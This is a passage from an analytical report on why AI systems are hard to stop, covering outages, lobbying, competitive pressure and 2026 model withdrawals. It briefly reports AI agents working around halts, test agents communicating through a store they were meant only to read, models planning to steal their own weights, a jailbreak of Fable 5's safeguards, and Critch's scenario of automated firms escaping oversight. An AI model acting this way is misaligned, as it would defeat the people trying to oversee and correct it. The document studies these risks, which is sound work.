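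A disaster in Quebec the same year shows that a stopped machine may still need another system's output. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive supplied with pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The explosions and fire killed 47 people.

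### Who can stop an AI agent

Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as email, databases and payment accounts. A program passes the model's instructions to those tools. The model, the program and the tools often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt the agent.

| Where someone can act | Who usually controls it | Why the halt may be incomplete |
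|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Other systems may still carry out earlier instructions |
| The connections to tools | Deployer | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
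| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Messages and payments already sent remain |

Suppose a hospital group, the deployer, uses such an agent to order drugs. No single party can stop the whole system. The group can cut the agent's access to its purchasing account but cannot stop the same agent from working for other hospitals. The developer can stop the model for everyone, but suppliers will still deliver whatever the agent has already ordered. The infrastructure operator, here a cloud company, can shut down the server but may not know which other programs on it the hospitals need.

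The list of sites is also incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them, but a channel like this is easy to overlook in advance.

Perez considers agentic AI the hardest case partly because a capable agent may work around an attempt to stop it. Divided control would be a problem even if the agent never did this. A fully corrigible model stops when its developer tells it to, but someone still has to cancel any order placed with a supplier and tell the hospital's pharmacists to take over.

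The people who control the different sites can cooperate voluntarily. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage internet addresses did so to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. One participant later recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Such a coalition might be enough when all its members want the same thing, but it would be less reliable if one of them stood to lose a large customer. None of the laws that Perez examined provides for a halt at several sites at once.

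A successful halt may also leave the damage in place. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts it to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and the population has no fallback during the several days it takes for their capacity to return. Although the agent is invented, the dependence on desalination is realistic. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

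### The CrowdStrike update

Two failures of shared software give some measure of how disruption spreads and how long it lasts. The first began on Friday 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing suspicious activity to look for. CrowdStrike (2024) describes the release as part of its regular operations.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crashes happened because the definition of the new type of check listed 21 inputs, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The company's tests missed the fault because they also accepted any value, and the tool that checked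 new files approved this one because it expected 21 inputs.

The CrowdStrike failure spread because so many organisations depended on the same product, not because one computer infected another. CrowdStrike had released a faulty file without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted because the company's software loads early in a computer's startup. Staff had to repair them one at a time.

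CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of installations of the affected type were back online after almost six days, and about 99% after almost eleven. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was by then more or less complete. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the cause of the outage in little more than an hour, but getting users' computers back online took days.

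The insurance modelling firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* lists losses of $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total.

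Parametrix published these modelled figures within days, and they omit smaller businesses and most of the world. The range is more informative than the total. An airline has to cancel flights within hours and then move its aircraft and crews back into position, whereas a manufacturer can often sell from stock while it repairs its computers.

### The Amazon cloud outage

The second failure did spread from one system to another. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services used directly.

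Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program wrote plans for updating the directory, and three independent copies of a second program carried them out. On the night of the disruption, one copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old plans and deleted that one, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. None of the copies could then apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

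| Service | Why it failed | Back to normal after |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its addresses had disappeared | About 3 hours |
| Launching new servers | The system that manages physical machines needed DynamoDB | About 14 hours |
| Load balancers, which share out traffic | New servers joined before their network settings arrived | About 14 hours |
| Some Redshift data warehouses | They were waiting for replacement servers | About 28 hours |

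Most of the delay came after engineers had repaired the original fault. The system that manages AWS's physical machines had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The work took so long that attempts expired and went back into the queue, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which was working again about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

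The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers, and the load balancers' health checks marked working servers as faulty. An automatic safeguard responded by taking capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by switching the safeguard off.

The failure also affected internal tools that AWS engineers needed to complete the repair. AWS reports that a temporary fix restored these tools after about an hour and a half. Customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a separate system gave it invalid account information, so it blocked legitimate users.

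The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down during the AWS outage, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop. AWS puts the main disruption at about 14 and a half hours, while ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) gives more than 15, based on measurements from outside AWS. AWS published no estimate of the cost to customers, so that cost cannot be compared with the cost of the CrowdStrike outage.

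Both failures were accidents. A planned withdrawal should begin more smoothly, because operators could warn users, choose a quiet hour and stop the systems in order. But the disruption might be worse in the following days. Both companies ended the disruption by restoring the same service, and in a withdrawal operators could not do that until the system was safe. Users would need a fallback until then.

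Planning doesn't prevent every mistake. In February 2017, an AWS employee following an established procedure tried to remove a few servers from a storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the employee entered part of the command incorrectly, removed many more servers than intended, and disrupted the service.

### Modules, spares and circuit breakers

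The Amazon outage also supports a more hopeful view. Servers that were already running in Northern Virginia kept running. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Afterwards, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide while it worked on a fix, and DynamoDB stayed in service. AWS could deliberately remove this one part of a large network because DynamoDB could run without it for a time.

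Engineers have several ways to make it easier to stop part of a system. Modular design divides the system into units that can fail or stop separately. Redundancy provides spare units to take over the work. In software, a circuit breaker stops one system from repeatedly calling another that has failed and gives a simpler response instead. For example, an online shop could accept orders while payments are down and charge customers later. The shop still depends on the payment system, but it can operate without it for a few hours.

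Suppose a country replaces its single power-dispatch system with ten regional ones that can cover for each other, each normally running at 80% of capacity. Eight can handle the total work at full capacity, so operators can take two out at a time and repair all ten in five rounds. In the five-system example, the loop would no longer prevent a repair, because data-centre control would always have power dispatch to rely on.

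After a faulty update crashed computers in July 2024, CrowdStrike began sending new files to successively larger groups of machines, pausing to look for problems before each expansion. If the first group in July had contained 1% of the machines, and staff had noticed the crashes before going further, the other 99% would have escaped. An operator could also withdraw an AI system gradually, starting with a few users and watching for failures in other systems. This would reveal some unrecorded dependencies while limiting the disruption, but a serious danger might not leave enough time for it.

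Modules that look separate can depend on each other. AWS's regions are supposed to fail independently, but during the 2025 outage, customers of its Redshift service around the world could not run some queries because the software checked their user groups through the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* (2024) describes an earlier incident in which a problem in one internal unit affected at least six other services.

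Spare units can also cause accidents. AWS ran three copies of its updating program so that one could carry on if another failed, but the outage began when two of them interfered with each other. Perrow had warned that added safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. Spare capacity also costs money even in years without a failure. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage prompted software engineers to discuss redundancy, running services in several regions, and leaving public clouds.

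As Sourbut pointed out, redundancy also makes a system harder to stop completely. Suppose an AI system runs as 100 copies, any one of which can keep the service going, and an order to stop works on each copy 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop at the first attempt is only 37%. A second order to the survivors raises it to 99%, so stopping the system is feasible for anyone who has a complete list of the copies and authority over all of them. When several companies and countries run the copies, there may be nobody who has the list or the authority.

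The ten regional dispatch systems illustrate both effects. With ten systems, engineers can easily repair a fault in one region, or a fault in all ten that they know how to fix. But if the flaw is in the AI model that all ten share and nobody has a safe replacement, the operators can withdraw only two systems, because the country's electricity supply needs the other eight.

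## Vested interests and competition among those who could stop the systems

The operators of the ten regional dispatch systems would keep eight of them running even if nobody made money from them. In other cases, the public could manage without an AI system, but the people able to stop it would lose income or votes, or fall behind a rival. A correction can then fail even if it would benefit society as a whole.

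### Why a worthwhile stop can fail

Suppose switching off a group of AI systems would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people and would cost each of 1,000 firms $1 million. The public would gain $3 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so society would be $2 billion better off.

Now suppose a $20 million political campaign would decide the matter. If everyone who stood to gain shared the cost, each would pay about 7 cents. But someone who pays nothing still gets the $10, and 7 cents makes no noticeable difference to the campaign, so a self-interested person lets others pay. The economist Mancur Olson developed this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry on the theory, he notes that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and has most of them as members.

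The firms face the same temptation. A $20 million campaign would save each firm only $1 million, so none would pay for it alone, and each might hope that the other 999 will pay. Olson describes two conditions that can solve this problem. One is "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. A trade association might offer insurance or technical advice only to firms that pay their dues, and $20,000 from each firm would then cover the campaign.

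The other condition is that the group is small, and it helps if some members have much more at stake than others. If ten AI companies would each bear $90 million of the $1 billion loss, any one of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. The other 990 firms would benefit for free, a result Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson's prediction, which Elinor Ostrom says became known as the "zero contribution thesis", applies only to people who act out of self-interest. Many people give money to causes they believe in, and voting takes very little time or effort.

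People may also oppose a correction that would benefit them because they don't know that it would. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, explained this with an example about freer trade, which also works for AI. Of 100 workers, 40 know that they would each gain 0.2 units of income if an AI system were gone. The other 60 work for firms that rely on the system. Twenty of them would find better-paid work and also gain 0.2, while 40 would lose 0.2. The withdrawal would therefore benefit 60 of the 100 workers. But if none of those 60 employees can tell which group they will be in, each expects

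(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

and the withdrawal loses by 60 votes to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but they can then see the result and reverse it. If they reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade despite opposition from business, which later became the strongest defender of the change. In a reply, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone added that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it favours, so they may vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it at the start with full information. A withdrawal of AI could win supporters in this way if it lasted long enough, but adopting AI can also win them.

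### Investments that create their own defenders

Companies that use an AI system have an obvious reason to lobby for it. Coate and Morris argued in *Policy Persistence* (1995, final version 1999) that policies become harder to remove once they exist because companies invest to take advantage of them, which makes the policies worth more to those companies. Influence alone doesn't explain this, since a group with enough influence to keep a policy should also have had enough to obtain it in the first place.

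Suppose a company would earn $10 million this year without an AI system and $14 million with it, but the system would do $10 million of harm to the public. Moving to the system costs $3 million, and so does moving away from it. A politician decides whether to permit the system and will accept $3 of loss to society for every $1 in campaign contributions.

| | Before the company adopts the system | After the company adopts it |
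|---|---|---|
| Most the company would pay for permission | 14 − 3 − 10 = $1 million | 14 + 3 − 10 = $7 million |
| Society's loss if the politician permits the system | 10 + 3 − 4 = $9 million | 10 − 3 − 4 = $3 million |
| Least the politician would accept | $3 million | $1 million |

Before adoption, the politician wants $3 million and the company would pay only $1 million, so the system stays out of use. After adoption, the politician wants only $1 million and the company would pay up to $7 million, so the system stays in use. Society would be $3 million better off without it, even after paying to switch. The most the company would pay rises by $6 million, twice the switching cost, because it has already paid to adopt the system and would have to pay again to stop using it.

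This result depends on Olson's. Coate and Morris assume that only the company lobbies, since each citizen loses too little to take part. If the public could also make offers, it would pay up to $10 million to get rid of the system and outbid the company.

In the model, entrenchment can also do harm before anyone adopts a policy. A politician who expects a policy to become permanent may refuse to introduce it, even if everyone would benefit from it for a few years. A government might likewise turn down an AI system that would be useful in an emergency because it doubts that anyone could remove it afterwards.

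### Who would lose from a stop

If larger investments create stronger defenders, AI should have very strong ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts investment in the AI industry at almost $1 trillion for the year, and the industry's size at about 3.6% of the US economy.

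Most of this money has gone into assets that can outlast any particular model. If a regulator withdrew one company's model, a cloud company that ran it might lose little, because its data centres could run another. It would lose far more if every advanced model had to stop.

Developers also have a reason to doubt evidence of danger. According to the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, when AI companies saw their models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), the companies explained each incident away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Either explanation could be correct in a particular case, but both suit a company that would lose revenue by taking the incident seriously.

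Anthropic's accounts show part of what investors have at stake. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that loss was an accounting charge for shares promised to investors, and the operating loss was $693 million. The company sold shares to the public in November at a reported valuation of about $2 trillion. The shares began falling less than a day later and lost more than 20%, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. A 20% fall in a $2 trillion company costs its shareholders $400 billion.

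Anthropic could keep selling the same services after its shares fell in value, so its shareholders' loss was not a loss of output. If the order to stop an AI system caused a similar fall, shareholders would count all of it in C. A government adding up the cost to society should count the lost services and any damage that spreads through the financial system. If it also added the fall in share prices, it would count some losses twice, because those prices partly reflect the profits the services would have earned.

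Lenders and savers also have money at stake in AI, although the available figures come from politicians making a case. In a draft resolution, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) claims that AI-related companies owe trillions of dollars, much of it to private lenders that regulators do not supervise, and that their borrowing for data centres is several times their projected revenue. He also claims that AI-related shares produced as much as 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since October 2022. If that is roughly right, many Americans with pensions are invested in AI without having chosen to be.

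Governments can gain from AI as tax collectors, users and owners. OpenAI's chief executive has offered the US government 5% of the company, an offer the administration considered, according to the same Townhall article that describes Anthropic's accounts. A government that accepted would lose money whenever a regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw a profitable product. Individual officials can also have investments in AI. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* quotes the resolution's claim that the White House official responsible for AI held stakes in at least 449 companies linked to it while pushing to remove government obstacles. This does not show that his investments influenced his advice. President Trump has also insisted on beating China in AI, and a government with that aim would count losing its lead as part of C.

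Some users have a stake that isn't financial. The people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o were attached to that particular model, so a better replacement did not satisfy them. They were scattered, like Olson's consumers, but each felt the loss strongly and they could find one another online.

### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the US elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it raised $125 million. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter oversight, and one of its groups raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm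 Fight* reports the results, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. The race involving Bores, who designed New York's AI law, is more informative. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as its rival spent opposing him. Other factors may have decided the race, but a politician considering an AI law could still take it as a warning.

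The industry's money was less effective once voters were paying attention. The Intercept's analysis of official records, described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had considered safe. Her defeat was part of a national Democratic wave, so it can't be attributed to AI alone.

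In an exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. These voters are the large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay unorganised. They did not need to organise, because the election was taking place anyway and politicians could read the polls. But HR NEWS notes that voters do not yet rank AI among their most important issues, and politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect votes.

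Public First's spending is also consistent with Olson's theory. Half the money that Scripps News traced came from one company, as the theory predicts when one member of a group cares much more than the rest. That company also develops AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the government regulates its rivals.

The money is for blocking bills as well as winning seats. Opponents of a federal bill need to succeed at only one of three stages, because the bill has to pass the House, pass the Senate, where a determined minority can require 60 of the 100 votes, and then avoid a presidential veto. If a bill had a 60% chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would become law about 22% of the time.

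The same obstacles can work against the industry. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes a dispute over whether a single national system should override state AI laws. Opponents of that system also need to block it at only one stage. A donor's support doesn't guarantee a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

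These campaigns were about how strictly to regulate AI, and regulation threatens the industry much less than a withdrawal of AI systems would. Leading the Future's $54 million was less than 0.01% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest that year. Companies facing an order to withdraw their main product could afford to spend far more.

### The debate over rescuing AI companies

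During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government rescued several large banks and two car makers. Some politicians want it to rule out doing the same for AI companies. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) announced on 29 October that Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats had introduced a resolution against such rescues. It opposes bailing out companies if an AI bubble collapses and calls for helping workers, retirees and low-income communities instead.

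Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's article about him. Some conservatives agree with them. Townhall's opinion piece on the House resolution argues that investors examine a company more carefully when they don't expect taxpayers to cover their losses. HR NEWS points out that nobody has proposed a rescue.

The House resolution would not bind anyone, and a promise not to rescue AI companies is hard to keep. Suppose that in a crisis a rescue would cost $100 billion, while letting the companies fail would cost the economy $500 billion. The government would save the country $400 billion by breaking its promise. Lenders who expect a rescue will lend to AI companies at lower interest rates, the companies will build more, and a failure will become still more expensive.

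The same exposure makes a correction harder, because a government that withdrew a dangerous AI system might set off the bankruptcies it feared. Helping workers and savers directly would reduce the damage from a failure and so weaken the temptation to mount a rescue. That part of the resolution may therefore matter more than the promise.

An AI company's systems can also stay in use after the company fails. A bankrupt company can keep operating under a court's supervision, or sell its models and data centres to another company. A government could therefore refuse to save the shareholders with almost no disruption to the hospitals that use the company's systems. For the same reason, a financial collapse would not necessarily remove a dangerous system.

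### The production web

Even if nobody lobbied and no government feared a crash, a company might keep a harmful system running because its rivals would keep running theirs. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of which people, companies or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person tries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It may also be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

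The production web is his main example for AI. It begins when competing technology companies sell software that can do much of a manager's job. Managers give it more and more of their work, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, property, construction and utilities then start trading mainly with one another, because they can agree deals faster than companies run by people. Eventually they need nothing from outside the web. They move from ordinary banks to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer follow their transactions.

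The public receives many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they can no longer stop the companies. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland, until humanity dies out.

In Critch's second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline in importance. The outcome is the same each time because competition rewards whoever produces faster.

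One company's good intentions may not be enough. Suppose ten equal AI companies together cause $10 billion of expected harm a year, or $1 billion each. One of them would lose $500 million by stopping, but its rivals would pick up 90% of its business and cause the harm that went with it. Stopping would prevent only $100 million of harm, so even a company that cared about strangers as much as its own shareholders would carry on. If all ten stopped together, they would lose $5 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm.

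But a joint stop would also leave customers with no rival to turn to. If their losses came to more than $5 billion, the stop would do more damage than it prevented. Competition makes it pointless for one company to stop alone, so the companies would have to stop together, and their customers' dependence makes that costly.

Critch's third version includes this second problem. Some people ask the government to shut the production web down, but the government can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. In all his versions, though, the companies' facilities are well defended by the end. The stories combine entrenchment with something close to deliberate resistance, so they don't show that dependence alone would prevent a shutdown.

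Rivals also cannot always quickly fill the gap left when a large developer pauses, because they need chips and data centres to take on new customers, and these may take years to build. Such a pause could therefore reduce total AI use for some time. And when only one company's system has a fault, having rivals makes correction easier, as in the hospital group's case.

Competition does not always reduce safety. Critch cites research on industries in which companies competed to have higher standards. Whether they do depends on the structure of the market. In a comment on the post, tkgilbert (Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea) lists monopolies, regulation, unions and regulators under the industry's influence as things to examine before any particular company. Critch recommends that developers build systems that are strongly opposed to pushing people aside, and that governments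 and companies reduce the pressure to compete or find better ways to cooperate.

### Would aligned systems help their owners coordinate?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that followed that Critch's story depends on the AI systems being misaligned, or not doing what their owners want. In the story, the companies' shareholders lose their wealth and then their lives. Christiano argued that an AI chief executive working for them would foresee this, explain it to the board and help it reach agreements with other companies. People already compete and trade without losing sight of what they want, he said, and replacing them with machines that faithfully represent them should not change that.

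Christiano also thought that looking after people would make a company only slightly less competitive. He gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his argument.

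Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his story, the board at first meets the AI chief executive regularly to check that its decisions are still what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will drift away from the board's wishes. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to agree on this, and Critch suggests that competition law could be one obstacle. All the companies become harder to control, even though each AI has obeyed its instructions.

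For Christiano, an AI that keeps its owners content day to day while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch therefore disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means, but also about where work is needed. Christiano thought improving alignment was the easiest way to prevent such an outcome, while Critch expected companies to do much of that work for their own benefit and wanted more researchers to study cooperation.

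Carl Shulman supported Christiano, arguing that the governments of the United States, its allies and China were rich and powerful enough to restrain companies, and few enough to bargain with each other. He expected them to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them that competition was about to kill everyone, as they have acted to avoid nuclear war. Critch replied that the harm would build up through advantages too small to alarm anyone at the time. He put the chance that such a race would lead to human extinction this century at 10% or more, based on personal judgement rather than a calculation.

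Christiano and Shulman's objection is strong against the ending of Critch's story, since it is hard to see why boards and governments with honest, capable advisers would go on until everyone was dead. It is weaker against the claim that people will fail to correct AI systems, because correction is most urgent when the systems are not aligned and their advice is unreliable. Owners may also want things that the public does not. An AI that served its owners perfectly could help ten companies agree on a lobbying campaign as easily as on a safety standard. The same kind of help might let millions of consumers organise with almost no effort or expense, which would weaken Olson's argument, but whether they would use it is unknown.

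### Companies and staff who asked for restraint

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

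This is evidence against the simplest account of vested interests, in which companies with billions at stake always oppose restraint. It fits the example of the ten companies better. A developer gives up little by admitting outside evaluators, so Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to do so without waiting for the rest. A company that slows down could lose its position, and Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate on slowing down. A company would make such a proposal if it sincerely wanted a slower pace, but also if it expected its rivals to refuse.

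OpenAI's pauses in training that summer are stronger evidence, since the company acted before its rivals had agreed to do the same. But the pauses interrupted work on future models, whereas withdrawing a system takes away something customers already use.

Olson's theory gives some reason to expect AI companies to agree on a slowdown, because only a handful build the most advanced models and small groups can bargain. The concentration that helps an industry block a law could also help it slow down together. But one large company may be enough to prevent an agreement. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed a model. If the others slowed down, Meta would have the most to gain by carrying on.

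People within a company can also have different interests. While Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the network that opposed strict regulation. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees, angry about the campaign against Bores, strongly objected. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so they have more influence at work than most employees. But many own shares in their employer, so they would lose money if they persuaded it to withdraw a profitable model.

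## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

Companies and governments withdrew several AI systems in 2025 and 2026. In each case someone either accepted the cost of correction, C, or postponed it, and those decisions give some idea of how large C was. Users could switch to other models, so these cases don't show what would happen if every advanced model disappeared.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

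Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems against attack. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

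The government's order applied only to some users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. A company that already knew which customers were American could have complied with much less disruption to its customers.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling such a widely used product, and that the same standard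 would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. The company was defending its own product, though by its account government researchers who tested the safeguards also found them extraordinarily strong.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, a little under three weeks after it was withdrawn. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The correction therefore left users with a slightly less useful product even after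 the withdrawal ended.

The withdrawal caused very little disruption for most users. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to whatever they had used at the start of the week. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not estimate its effect on customers. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 is more troubling because its users were trying to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. It was withdrawn to prevent attacks, but this also took a tool away from people working to prevent them.

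The government acted when C was close to its lowest, on evidence that Anthropic considered thin. This fits Collingridge's dilemma, but the low C may not have been the deciding factor. Officials may have thought the potential harm, H, was very high, or may have seen little of the customers' loss as their own.

Perez reports that in the same weeks OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. A delay disrupts less than a withdrawal because nobody has yet arranged their work around the model.

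### Claude in the US military

The government's order to stop using Claude altogether is a better test of entrenchment, because American forces had used Claude since 2024. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how they used it. Analysts worked in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They fed this material into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

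The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to phase out technology that PBS describes as embedded in military platforms.

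The same day, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He also barred the Pentagon's contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The organisation that would find it hardest to stop thus got the longest phase-out. The extra time keeps C down, but if a system is withdrawn because it is dangerous, the same policy leaves it running longest where it can do the most damage.

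Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the wider ban, effective a week later. According to DW, she said the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for its public criticism.

In Washington, an appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's designation under the other law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Defence contractors could then use Claude for other customers but not for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk, and civilian agencies could keep using it. The order had bound those agencies for about five weeks.

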